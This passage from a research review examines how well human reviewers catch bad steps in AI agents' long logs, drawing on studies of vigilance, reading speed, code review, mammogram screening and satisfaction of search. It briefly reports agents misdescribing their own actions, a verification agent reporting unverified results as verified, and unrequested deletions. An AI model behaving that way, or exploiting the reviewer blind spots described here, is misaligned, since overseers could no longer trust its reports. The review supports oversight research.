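| Chronological log | 20 of 60 (33%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| Same facts organized by consequence | 13 of 60 (22%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

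These results show no sign that people miss more in longer workflows, but the sample is small. For the chronological log, a simple 95% interval runs from 15 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals in the 12-step workflows to 18 points more. Twelve steps is also only about half the length of the median coding session described earlier, so the result provides little evidence about logs of 250 steps.

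Hossain and colleagues included workflow length and trial order (how many decisions a person had already made) in their statistical model, but they report no coefficient for either. The coefficient for trial order would have been especially useful, because it might have shown whether people's approvals changed as the session went on.

The results by type of violation come closer to testing the effect of distance between a step and its evidence. People with the chronological log approved 10 of 40 requests that were unsafe on their own (25%) and 29 of 80 that were unsafe only in light of earlier steps (36%), as expected if distance makes violations harder to detect. However, they approved only 7 of 30 requests whose danger depended on a chain of several steps (23%), which should have been the hardest to recognize. The groups are small and overlap, so chance could account for either difference.

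These volunteers also knew which action to check. Someone reading a finished log doesn't, so distance could matter more to them.

### How far trained annotators agree

If nobody has measured how detection changes with trajectory length, agreement between annotators might offer an indirect clue, because two people who both find the bad steps should mark the same ones.

Qi and colleagues had three computer science undergraduates inspect all 1,373 steps of the 50 failed trajectories mentioned above. The annotators had first trained on other trajectories. They could mark a step as an error only if they cited specific evidence, such as a violated instruction or a contradicted tool result. The final set of 381 errors includes only steps that all three had marked.

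The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.538, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together with the 381 unanimous errors, that value implies that the annotators split two to one on roughly a third of the steps. These trajectories averaged only 27 steps, so deciding which steps are bad is hard even in a log of ordinary length. More than a quarter of the steps contained an error, so the annotators also got much more practice at finding errors than a reviewer who sees one bad step in fifty.

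Qi and colleagues don't break this figure down by length. Comparisons of longer and shorter trajectories come from a different task, in which annotators know the run failed and look for the single step that caused the failure.

| Trajectories | Average length | Pairs of annotators who chose the same step |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, customer-service tasks | 29 steps | 91% |
| Qi and colleagues, coding tasks | 120 steps | 67% |
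| Zhang and colleagues, mixed tasks | 156 steps | 40% |

Agreement may fall even more steeply than it appears to, because Qi and colleagues labelled 110 coding trajectories but discarded the 24 on which no two annotators chose the same step. Counting those as disagreements would lower the 67% to about 52%. Disagreements in the longest set were also often large. In 38% of pairs, the two annotators chose steps more than 20 apart.

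Length may not explain this difference, because the groups also differ in other ways. Code is harder to follow than a conversation with an airline customer. Qi and colleagues also showed their annotators suggested answers from three language models, which could have drawn the annotators towards the same step. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs model-written summaries for navigation, but the summaries did not suggest where the error was. Zhang's annotators might have agreed more often if they had all seen the same suggestion.

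A shared draft or a fixed search method may raise agreement between reviewers on difficult material, without necessarily making the labels more accurate. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two people independently reviewed complete coding trajectories after Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted the labels. Their two-rater kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) traced each failed coding run backwards from the failing test and agreed on the critical step with a kappa of 0.73. Agreement in both projects was higher than the 0.67 that Qi and colleagues obtained on the coding trajectories they kept.

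Annotators can also disagree about the cause of a failure without either of them missing an error. Two annotators might both notice a misread price at step 40 and an impossible booking at step 62, and disagree only about which one caused the failure. Either annotator would flag both errors if asked to flag every bad step. Qi and colleagues found that the number of errors per trajectory rises with length, so longer trajectories give annotators more to disagree about.

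### Language models also do worse on longer trajectories

Language models have the same trouble finding the critical step. When Qi and colleagues grouped trajectories by length, the existing methods they tested found the right step 35% to 50% of the time in short trajectories and less than 15% of the time in the longest. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on their own collection of trajectories and on an older one that averages 22 steps. The methods were right 30% to 36% of the time on the older collection and 3% to 13% of the time on the new one.

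Several possible explanations for the decline in the models' scores have nothing to do with human attention, so the decline may not be evidence about people, even though the annotators' agreement also falls. One is that Qi and colleagues used simple truncation to shorten trajectories before giving them to the models they prompted directly, so a model may never have received the step it was supposed to find. When they used the same truncation in their own system, its accuracy on the customer-service tasks fell from 53% to 20%.

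Scoring also makes long trajectories harder. A prediction counted as correct only if it named the exact step, and a random guess would be right one time in ten in a 10-step log but less than one time in a hundred in a 120-step log. The correct answers are also less certain in long trajectories, given how often human annotators disagreed about them.

The kind of task also matters, perhaps as much as length. Claude Opus 4.6 found the critical step in 17% of the coding trajectories, which averaged 120 steps, but in only 10% of trajectories from simulated household tasks, which were half as long. Zhang and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two collections cover different kinds of work.

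Some of the difficulty probably carries over to people, who also have to connect distant pieces of evidence and choose among more candidate errors. But a model's accuracy falls on long logs even though it doesn't get bored or tired. So if human reviewers miss more errors in longer logs, that alone doesn't show that their vigilance declined.

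## How review duration and time pressure affect detection

A longer log also takes longer to read, and a reviewer who has been reading for too long may miss problems because of the vigilance decrement. A reviewer who has too little time for each step may also miss problems, because they trade accuracy for speed. This can happen even if they started reading only a minute ago.

Spending more time on each step relieves time pressure but makes the session longer, so it matters whether time pressure or a longer session harms detection more.

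### How long a log takes to read

Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, according to Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, who pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. The messages in the five-agent run described earlier averaged about 80 words each. At that density, a 250-step log would take almost an hour and a half to read:

250 steps × 80 words = 20,000 words

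20,000 words ÷ 238 words a minute = 84 minutes

A reviewer with five minutes could read 1,190 words, which is 15 steps, or about 6% of the log. The table shows how much this amount depends on how they read.

| Way of reading | Words a minute | Time for the whole log | Share covered in five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for an out-of-place word in difficult text | 130 | 154 minutes | 3% |
| Slow end of the normal range | 175 | 114 minutes | 4% |
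| Average for non-fiction | 238 | 84 minutes | 6% |
| Fast end of the normal range | 300 | 67 minutes | 8% |
| Skimming for ideas | 450 | 44 minutes | 11% |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 31 minutes | 16% |

All the speeds come from Brysbaert's review. The skimming and scanning speeds are estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver and may be too high, since he also estimated normal reading at 300 words a minute.

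The first row is probably closest to log review. It comes from a speed test in which students read short passages and marked a word near the end that didn't fit the meaning. Students who took it in 1978 read only 130 words a minute. On a similar test with much easier passages, students typically read about 309. Logs are full of file paths, code and raw tool output, so 84 minutes is more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate of 80 words a step may also be too low. The failed search runs mentioned earlier averaged roughly 49,000 words, which would take nearly three and a half hours to read at the average speed.

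A reviewer who doesn't have time to read the whole log carefully can either read part of it carefully or rush through all of it. Carver (1982) presented 100-word passages at speeds from about 80 to 500 words a minute. People understood less of each passage as the speed rose, but because they were getting through more text, the amount they understood per minute increased up to about 300 words a minute before falling. If the same holds for logs, a reviewer with five minutes would take in the most by reading at about 300 words a minute, which would cover less than 8% of the log.

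A reviewer who takes in the most text doesn't necessarily catch the most bad steps. Someone scanning the Harlow log for the word "delete" could find the nine deleted files without understanding much else, but would miss that the agent had added a credit note it should have subtracted. Time pressure should therefore reduce detection more for errors the reader has to work out than for errors visible at a glance.

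Brysbaert also cites a review by Rayner and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. By that limit, anyone who approves the 250-step log in under 20 minutes has not read all of it.

Allowing the full 84 minutes would remove the time pressure, but it would take the reviewer well past the first half-hour, when most of the decline seen in laboratory studies occurs. Professional inspectors face the same choice, and there is some evidence about how well they perform.

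### Code inspection and the 60-minute rule

Programmers often hear that they should stop reviewing code after 60 to 90 minutes. Duerschmid writes in the online textbook *Modern Code Review* that reviewers find almost no defects after roughly an hour. If that were true, it would be strong evidence of a vigilance decrement in work much like log review. The textbook's sources include a 2006 book by Jason Cohen and a 2000 paper by Dunsmore, Roper and Wood.

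Cohen founded Smart Bear, which sold code-review software. His book describes ten months of reviews at Cisco, where 50 developers did 2,500 reviews using Smart Bear's Code Collaborator, as he told Dr. Dobb's in an interview. The company's summary, AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, graphs the defects found against the amount of code and the speed of review, but not against minutes elapsed. The one-hour limit comes from combining two other rules, that nobody should review more than 400 lines at once or go faster than 400 lines an hour.

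This doesn't follow, because the rules imply that 400 lines should take at least an hour but set no maximum time. A reviewer who goes through 400 lines at 200 lines an hour takes two hours and obeys both rules.

The summary also refers to "many other studies" without naming them. Smart Bear Software's later white paper, *Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, presents the limit as an observation that reviewers "simply wear out" after about 60 minutes. It doesn't name the other studies either.

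In *A Developer Does a Little Code Review*, part of a book chapter on Safari Books Online, Cohen later included a graph from the 2000 paper by Dunsmore and colleagues. It shows the average number of defects a person found at each point in a session, and the number drops sharply after 60 to 90 minutes.

A reviewer can find fewer new defects over time without losing attention, because each defect they find leaves fewer to discover. If a piece of code has 16 defects and a reviewer finds half of the remaining ones every half-hour, they find eight in the first half-hour, four in the second and two in the third.

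| Half-hour | Defects left at the start | Defects found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Third | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | 50% |

A graph of defects found can drop steeply even when the reviewer is as good at the end as at the beginning. One reason may be that inspectors have reached the end of the code. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood's *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems* describes three of their studies, in which students inspected about 100 lines an hour for an hour and a half to two hours, or at most about 200 lines. The students had never inspected code before, which is another reason to interpret the results cautiously.

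The 60-to-90-minute rule may be sensible, but the evidence usually given for it doesn't show that attention fades. Someone reading a log from start to finish keeps reaching new steps, so they won't necessarily run out of errors to find in the same way.

The Cisco data are more informative about time pressure. Reviewers who went faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour found far fewer defects per thousand lines, and Smart Bear concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 probably wasn't looking at the code. Smart Bear also advises managers to expect about 15 defects an hour. If that rate held at every speed, a reviewer would find 50 defects per thousand lines at 300 lines an hour, but only 15 at 1,000 lines an hour. Going faster would leave more defects in the code without increasing the number found per hour.

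However, nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so these figures aren't hit rates. Causation could also run the other way, since reviewers have to stop and write up each problem they find. According to Conley's blog summary of the study, the researchers didn't fully trust the defects logged in the software, so they instead counted defects from the discussions in 300 randomly chosen reviews.

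Even so, careful inspection is much slower than ordinary reading. If each step in a 250-step log filled five lines, reviewing it would take about three hours at 400 lines an hour and more than twelve at the pace of Dunsmore's students. These are probably overestimates, because a line of code often needs more thought than a line of log.

### Mammogram readers

The best evidence against a decline comes from breast screening in England, where two trained readers examine every woman's mammograms in batches with a median of 35 women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested whether order matters by randomly assigning each batch to be read by the second reader either in the same order as the first or in reverse.

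If readers become less vigilant during a batch, two readers who follow the same order will both be least vigilant when they assess the same women. If one of them reverses the order, the women at the end of one reader's batch will be at the start of the other's, so the pair should find more cancers between them.

Pairs of readers did not find measurably more cancers when they read scans in opposite orders than when they used the same order. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers. The pairs found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so it excludes a gain of that size.

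Individual readers' odds of detecting a cancer were also almost the same for the 40th woman in a batch as for the first. But 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so a decline could still appear later.

In a 2024 follow-up, *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues looked at longer sessions. They used the trial's time stamps to join batches that a reader had read less than 20 minutes apart. This gave them sessions of up to 200 cases, which take two hours at the median of 36 seconds a case. They also counted cancers found within three years of screening to estimate how many the readers had missed.

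The share of cancers detected did not change significantly over 200 cases, but readers became faster and recalled fewer women for further tests. A recall is their equivalent of flagging a step in a trajectory.

| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Most of the women whom readers stopped recalling as a batch went on did not have cancer, so overall accuracy improved. Recalls and reading times fell for both the first and second readers when they went through a batch in opposite orders, so the drop wasn't caused by easier cases coming later. Both measures also fell when the researchers compared only sessions of the same length, which means the pattern didn't come from quick, confident readers choosing longer sessions.

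"No significant change" still leaves room for a modest decline. The published odds ratio for detecting a cancer is 0.998 for every five extra cases. Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with a 95% interval running from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 3%. (Rounding errors compound too, so these figures are approximate.)

Signal detection theory suggests that detection should have declined somewhat. In sessions that followed at least eight hours without reading, the false alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases to 3.5% in cases 91 to 200. If the readers' d′ stayed the same and their hit rate began at 80%, the rise in criterion that produced this fall would also have lowered their hit rate to about 76%. That is a relative loss of 5%, well within the interval above.

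Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists. Over the first 100 cases of a session, the radiologists' cancer detections fell by 5% and their false alarms by 19%. In a statistical model, faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in detections. This analysis is a rare attempt to separate the effect of time already spent reviewing from the effect of time spent on each case. But the study did not include missed cancers, and radiologists may have moved difficult cases out of order.

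Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret both studies as showing a change in threshold, not a vigilance decrement. The two explanations overlap, because a rising threshold is also the best-supported part of the decrement seen in the laboratory. Mammogram readers may go through the same change as people watching Mackworth's clock, but lose far fewer detections because of it.

### Whether log reviewers would hold up as well

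Mammogram reading is a serious counterexample to the argument by analogy because it resembles log reading in ways that the clock task does not. The image stays in view, and the reader decides how long to look and when to stop. Targets are also about as rare as in the clock experiments. The readers were professionals doing their normal work on real patients, so the study avoids the artificial conditions that Hancock objected to. If looking for rare things for two hours automatically caused a decline as large as the one in the laboratory, the study should have found it.

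Detection could decline more over time in log review than in mammogram reading, because log reviewers have to remember more. A reader can judge one woman's mammograms without remembering the previous woman's, but a log reviewer often has to connect a step with an instruction from much earlier. Any decline caused by this memory load would not show up in mammogram reading.

The readers are also highly practised, as each has to examine the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite evidence that experts can sometimes sense an abnormality within a quarter of a second, which may let them speed up without missing much. To do the same, log reviewers would need to recognize bad steps at a glance, which they can't do when a bad step looks normal, as the Birch Paper entry does.

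Log reviewers may also flag less readily than the trial's readers. Only about one in five women recalled in the trial had cancer, so the readers started with a lenient criterion and could become stricter with little loss of detection. A log reviewer whose colleagues complain about false alarms may already be strict. A rise in criterion that lowers an 80% hit rate to 76% would lower a 60% hit rate to about 55%, nearly twice the relative loss.

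Time pressure may matter most. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who controlled how long they viewed each image, some of which contained simulated threats. Their performance showed little sign of declining over time when the workload was low or medium, but it did decline when the workload was high. The sample is small, but the result suggests that controlling the pace protects people only if they have enough time to use that control. A contractor who has to check forty logs by the end of the day might be in a similar position to the screeners with the high workload, even if he can in principle spend as long as he likes on each step.

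Besides the baggage and Norwegian studies, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only two earlier studies of real work, both of radar operators. In the wartime study, detection fell after 30 to 45 minutes, but the other study found no decline among 16 operators watching live air traffic with simulated targets mixed in.

### Security analysts over two cases

Security analysts' work more closely resembles log review, because they investigate alerts by piecing together records of who did what on a computer system. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports an experiment in which 148 participants each investigated two alerts, one about publicly accessible cloud storage and one about a failed login. Some worked manually, while others used an AI product from Dropzone AI. The researchers scored each investigation on seven things a good one should cover.

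| Change from first to second case | Manual | With Dropzone AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of investigation | Down 29% | Down 16% |
| Length of written steps | Down 27% | Up 7% |
| Length of conclusions | Down 20% | Down 14% |
| Correct verdicts | 68% to 63% | 97% to 85% |

The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that analysts using Dropzone AI's product were "more resistant to fatigue". The article promotes the product, so its interpretation deserves some suspicion, and the last row suggests the opposite. The share of correct verdicts fell by 12 percentage points with the product and only 5 without it, although the product's users were more accurate on both cases.

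Two cases are also too few to measure fatigue. The second alert may have been harder, or people may have skipped more of the seven expected points on that kind of alert. Giving half the participants the cases in the opposite order would help to rule out these explanations, but the article doesn't mention doing so. The groups are also hard to compare because participants with the product finished the two cases 45% and 61% faster, so they had spent less time working when they reached the second.

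Shorter notes don't necessarily mean worse checking. After writing up one case in full, a participant might reasonably decide that the next needs less explanation. Fatigue could also explain the less complete notes, but they are weak evidence of what happens over a shift.

### Models of a reviewer who tires

With so little data, some researchers have assumed a curve for the decline and worked out its consequences. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a person who answers an agent's approval prompts. A guard, which is software that scores how risky each action looks, either lets the action run or escalates it, meaning that it pauses the agent and asks the person. In the model, the person's reliability is the chance that they stop a dangerous action put in front of them:

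reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C)

Reliability is 1 for the first C reviews and then falls. With C = 25, the person catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% of them after 45 reviews, and 20% from the 65th review onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 coding-agent actions, a sample deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The simulation then compared escalating different shares of actions.

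| Reviews before decline (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking the reviewer about every action is worse than asking about two-thirds of them, because questions about harmless actions make the reviewer less reliable on later ones. Suppose the reviewer is still fresh, has a long run of questions ahead, and each later action has a 5% chance of being dangerous. An extra question moves every later one back by one place, which lowers reliability by 0.02 at each place along the decline. These losses add up to the whole fall in reliability from 1 to 0.2, so the extra question reduces the expected number of dangerous actions caught later by 0.8 × 5%, or 0.04. It is therefore worth asking only if the current action has more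 than a 4% chance of being dangerous.

If reliability fell only from 1 to 0.95, which is closer to what happened in the Norwegian screening study, the same question would reduce detection by 0.25% of a catch. Almost every question would then be worth asking, ignoring the time it takes. The case for asking fewer questions depends on how far reliability falls, which is an assumption in the model.

Turan describes the result as a direct consequence of the assumed curve, not a finding about real people. The curve is much steeper than anything in the mammogram data. Turan's reviewer loses 80% of their reliability within 40 reviews, while even the pessimistic end of the interval for mammogram readers is a loss of about 21% over 200. Turan also acknowledges that the starting point is too optimistic, because fresh reviewers make mistakes too. Volunteers in the approval experiment described earlier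 made many mistakes, although each made only 12 decisions.

The model also counts reviews instead of minutes, so a reviewer who spends two seconds on each prompt tires as much per prompt as one who spends two minutes. This means the model can't represent time pressure. It also doesn't include false alarms, so it can't separate a loss of sensitivity from a change in criterion.

Turan calls for a human study to fit the fatigue curve, and thinks this would be the first such curve measured for reviewing agents' actions. The study would need to record how long people spend on each action as well as how many they have reviewed.

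Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, decides whether an AI or a human expert should classify each image in a series. The simulated expert first improves with practice and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

performance = base + (peak − base) ÷ (1 + e^(k × (cases so far − midpoint)))

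In one of their example curves, performance starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%, with k = 0.09. The table applies that curve to a 200-case session, with the midpoint at case 100, and compares it with Turan's curve for C = 25.

| Cases reviewed so far | Turan | FALCON example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 25 | 100% | 95% |
| 50 | 50% | 95% |
| 65 | 20% | 93% |
| 100 | 20% | 73% |
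| 200 | 20% | 50% |

Both curves describe a reviewer who tires, but after 65 cases the reviewer in the first misses four in five problems, while the reviewer in the second still catches almost all of them. A manager who used the first curve to limit sessions would stop people when, according to the second, they were still near their best.

FALCON also makes better use of the reviewer than a fixed threshold does. It tracks how many cases the expert has handled, so it can send a hard case to a fresh expert and leave a similar one to the AI later on. In the simulations, this was more accurate than methods that assume an expert never tires. A similar system for an agent's actions would let more of them run without approval as the reviewer's session went on, which is safe only if the guard can recognize the dangerous ones by itself. Turan's guard couldn't do this on the hard cases, where it had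 to escalate nearly all the safe actions to avoid letting any dangerous ones through.

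## Where in a trajectory misses cluster

Both of these fatigue curves depend only on how many items a person has already reviewed. When someone reads a log from top to bottom, that number is also the step's position, so the curves imply that misses cluster towards the end. However, people don't always read logs in order, and errors aren't spread evenly through them.

### Position and time on task

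If every reviewer starts at step 1 and spends 15 seconds on each step, they all reach step 230 after about 57 minutes. A high miss rate there could come from nearly an hour of reading or from something else about being late in the log. For example, the user's request is 229 steps back, the reviewer has seen a long run of good steps, and they may be hurrying to finish. Position and time on task rise together, so we can't separate their effects using data from these reviewers.

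Comparing logs that someone reviews in a row can partly separate the effect of declining vigilance from that of distance from the user's request. A reviewer who gets through eight 30-step logs in an hour starts the eighth after about 52 minutes. If their vigilance has declined, they should miss more in that log than in the first, even near the top. If distance from the request causes the misses, the miss rate should reset with each log. A counterbalanced design that varies both where the bad step lies and when reviewers reach it would separate the two effects properly.

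If a reviewer's hit rate declines steadily, misses are most common at the end of the log. For example, if the hit rate falls evenly from 80% to 60% over 240 steps, the reviewer misses 22.5% of bad steps around step 30 and 37.5% around step 210. If the decline instead levels off after about 35 minutes, as Teichner estimated, the miss rate hardly changes after step 140.

### How people read an agent's log

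In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people review an agent's work on five tasks, including booking travel, processing invoices and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task. For the other four, they waited until the agent had finished, then thought aloud as they looked for mistakes.

Participants typically began by comparing the final screenshot with the result they expected. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the whole history for an overview, then went through it step by step from the beginning until they found the mistake. They went on to look for an error in 35 of the 40 trials. Two participants who knew Overcooked well jumped straight to key moments in the game instead.

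In three of the Overcooked trials, participants saw that the result was wrong but failed to find the first error. The agent had carried on after its mistake, and the participants said they had expected it to correct itself later. This expectation is reasonable, since agents repair many of their own errors, but it gives people a reason to pass over a mistake they have just read.

This reading order predicts a different pattern of misses than the vigilance account does. In a hypothetical 240-step log, steps 30, 90, 150 and 210 are bad. Step 210 leaves a visibly wrong result, which the reader notices at once. They then read from the beginning, catch 80% of the bad steps they reach, never tire, and stop at the first one they flag. In the last column, they also excuse step 30 half the time they notice it, because they expect the agent to fix it.

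| Bad step | Steady vigilance decline | Result first, then stop at the first error | Same, with early errors sometimes excused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78% | 80% | 40% |
| 90 | 73% | 16% | 48% |
| 150 | 68% | 3% | 10% |
| 210 | 63% | 100% | 100% |

These reviewers look at the end of the log while they are fresh, so they are least likely to miss errors there and most likely to miss them in the middle. Fatigue would therefore not concentrate misses at the end, where the vigilance account predicts the most.

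An error near the end of a trajectory is easier to catch only if it shows in the result. The deletion in the original Harlow log comes at step 9 of 10, but someone who checks only the budget sheet and the final message would miss it, because neither gives any sign of it. The most frequent agent error in Zhou and colleagues' trials was also easy to overlook, because the agent's description of a step didn't match what it had done. In one case the agent described clicking July 4th, while the screenshot showed July 9th. A reader who skims the descriptions will miss an error like this wherever it occurs in the trajectory.

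The low figures in the middle come from assuming that the reader stops after one error. That makes sense for Zhou and colleagues' participants, since the agent would redo everything from that point, but not for a contractor whose job is to flag every bad step. The study also had only eight participants, too few to establish how most people read, and thinking aloud may have made them more methodical than usual.

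### File order in code review

The best controlled evidence on position comes from code review, where tools such as GitHub list the changed files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. Without telling them, the researchers had put one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half the participants, chosen at random, the researchers swapped those two files.

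One defect was a corner case. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code gave level 2 no discount. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program apply a second shipping charge to British orders.

| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
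| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Participants had 64% lower odds of finding the corner-case defect when it was in the last file. The odds, meaning the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't, fell from 34 ÷ 22 (1.55) to 18 ÷ 32 (0.56). The share of people who found it fell by less, about 41% in relative terms. For the missing break, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

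Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position matters more for defects that take more mental effort to find. A reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation to find the corner case, whereas an experienced programmer can recognize a missing break on sight. If they are right, a late position in a log should reduce the chance of noticing that the agent added a credit note more than it reduces the chance of noticing a deletion. Both code defects were harder to find in the last file, but the two effects could easily be the same size, since a rough test comparing them gives a p-value of about 0.25.

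The experiment gives good evidence that position affects detection, because the same defect was easier to find in one place than the other. It doesn't show that vigilance is the cause, since anyone who read the files in order also reached the last one later. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have given the last file less time. Because the defects were in only two positions, the experiment can't distinguish a steady decline from a dip in the middle.

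When the researchers asked about the corner-case defect, 73% of participants said its position had made no difference. Reviewers' own impressions may therefore be a poor guide to where they miss things.

Records of real reviews show weaker signs of the same effect. In 219,476 GitHub pull requests, Fregnan and colleagues found that files listed later received fewer comments, even after allowing for the number of lines changed and whether the file was a test. However, fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed defects.

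Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for missed defects more directly, in 330,343 sets of changes. They counted a file as defective if the next set of changes to touch it fixed a bug. In first position, 56.7% of files were defective, compared with 61.5% in 30th position. The relationship is very weak, with defective files at an average position of 8.95 and the others at 8.58. Only large sets of changes have a 30th file, and large sets may be riskier for other reasons. The measure is also loose, since it labels more than half of all files as defective.

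Rahman and colleagues say the earlier experiment showed that people were 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file. This confuses odds with probability. The correct figures are 69% for the corner-case defect and 43% for both defects together. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from the alphabetical order, often starting with large changes or tests. For those reviewers, a file's place in the list is weak evidence of when they read it.

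### Satisfaction of search

Code reviewers and radiologists usually have to find every problem, but finding one can make people less likely to find the next. Radiologists call this satisfaction of search. In *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) report that it can account for up to a third of some kinds of radiological reading error.

Researchers describe three explanations for why people miss a second target after finding a first. People may feel satisfied after the first find and stop looking too soon. They may start looking for more of what they just found. Or the first find may take up attention and memory that they need to find the second.

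An experiment supports the first explanation. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for semi-transparent faces in pictures of forests. People found a faint face 58.3% of the time when it was alone, but 48.1% of the time when the picture also contained an obvious one. Among 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%.

People who missed the faint face searched for 16.5 seconds when it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds when they had already found an obvious one. Those who tended to stop sooner after finding a face also showed a larger effect. The instructions allowed an average of 30 seconds per picture, and this time pressure may have encouraged people to stop.

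Counting only the pictures in which people found the obvious face first can exaggerate this effect. It leaves out pictures in which the faint face was easy enough to find first, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Hollingworth and colleagues corrected for this. People found the faint face in 46.2% of the remaining pictures, compared with the 55.4% expected if finding the obvious face had made no difference.

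In real radiology, stopping early seems to explain fewer misses. Adamo and colleagues describe a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, but had either failed to recognize them or decided they were harmless. A reviewer who keeps scrolling after finding an error could likewise read the next error without recognizing it.

Chest CT scans are a closer match to logs, because radiologists go through them as a series of image slices. Hollingworth and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added an obvious nodule to half of the scans. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others. The total time barely changed, so recording only how long each scan took would not have revealed this shift.

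Satisfaction of search could be a serious problem in agent logs because most errors in a failed run don't cause the failure. Qi and colleagues studied these non-critical errors in a sample of 50 failed runs and found that agents later repaired some of them. Another 6.6% stayed in place without affecting anything, as when an agent counted four search results as two but never used the count, and a further 31.4% persisted to the end.

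A reviewer who stops at the first error they find will therefore usually miss the critical one. Each of these runs contains seven or eight errors, only one of them critical. If the critical error is equally likely to be any of eight, the first error found will be the critical one about one time in eight, however good the reviewer is at spotting errors. Few reviewers would stop so abruptly, though. In the forest experiment, an obvious face reduced detection of the faint one by about a sixth. The same relative loss would lower a hit rate of 80% to about 66%.

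Unrequested steps may be especially easy to miss. *How did I miss that?* distinguishes satisfaction of search from failures to notice incidental findings, which differ in kind from what the person is looking for. A radiologist looking for pneumonia, for example, might miss a cancer. The deletion in the Harlow log would be an incidental finding for a reviewer who opens the log to learn why the total is wrong.

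The code-review experiment found no sign of satisfaction of search. Twenty-six people found both defects, about as many as expected if finding one didn't affect finding the other. This is useful counterevidence because reading code resembles reading a log more than looking for faces does. But skilled reviewers should be more likely to find both defects, which could have hidden a small satisfaction-of-search effect. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a visible failure seemed to make people briefly more careful. Finding an error may both satisfy reviewers and make them more careful.

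### Where errors start

The number of misses at each point in a log also depends on how many errors occur there. Suppose 40 of 100 bad steps fall in the first quarter of their logs and 20 in each of the other quarters. With the steady decline in the earlier table, reviewers would miss nine in the first quarter and seven or eight in the last. The first quarter would have the most misses even though reviewers detect errors best there.

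Wang and colleagues traced where 95 failed runs went wrong. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the fault that led to the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and was often a wrong decision or an invented fact. They also cite *Failure as a Process*, which found that the first error in coding runs typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

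In the 486 failed customer-service and coding runs that Qi and colleagues labelled, the critical error often came later, in the middle or towards the end. Agents in these tasks spend many steps gathering information before they make an important decision. The first error in a run can also be early and harmless while the critical one comes later, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

An early fault may be hard to catch because it does not look wrong yet, even though a reader who starts at the beginning reaches it while fresh. Wang and colleagues found that 68 of the 95 runs (72%) contained evidence against the error before the visible symptom. In 32 of those, the evidence was already in the log when the fault entered. In the other 36, it appeared afterwards, so a reader had to notice it and connect it with a step they had already read.

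The agents rarely acted on this evidence. They did so in seven runs, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and received it but never mentioned it in 41. In one run, an agent responsible for verification noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A human reviewer who read that line carefully could have caught the problem.

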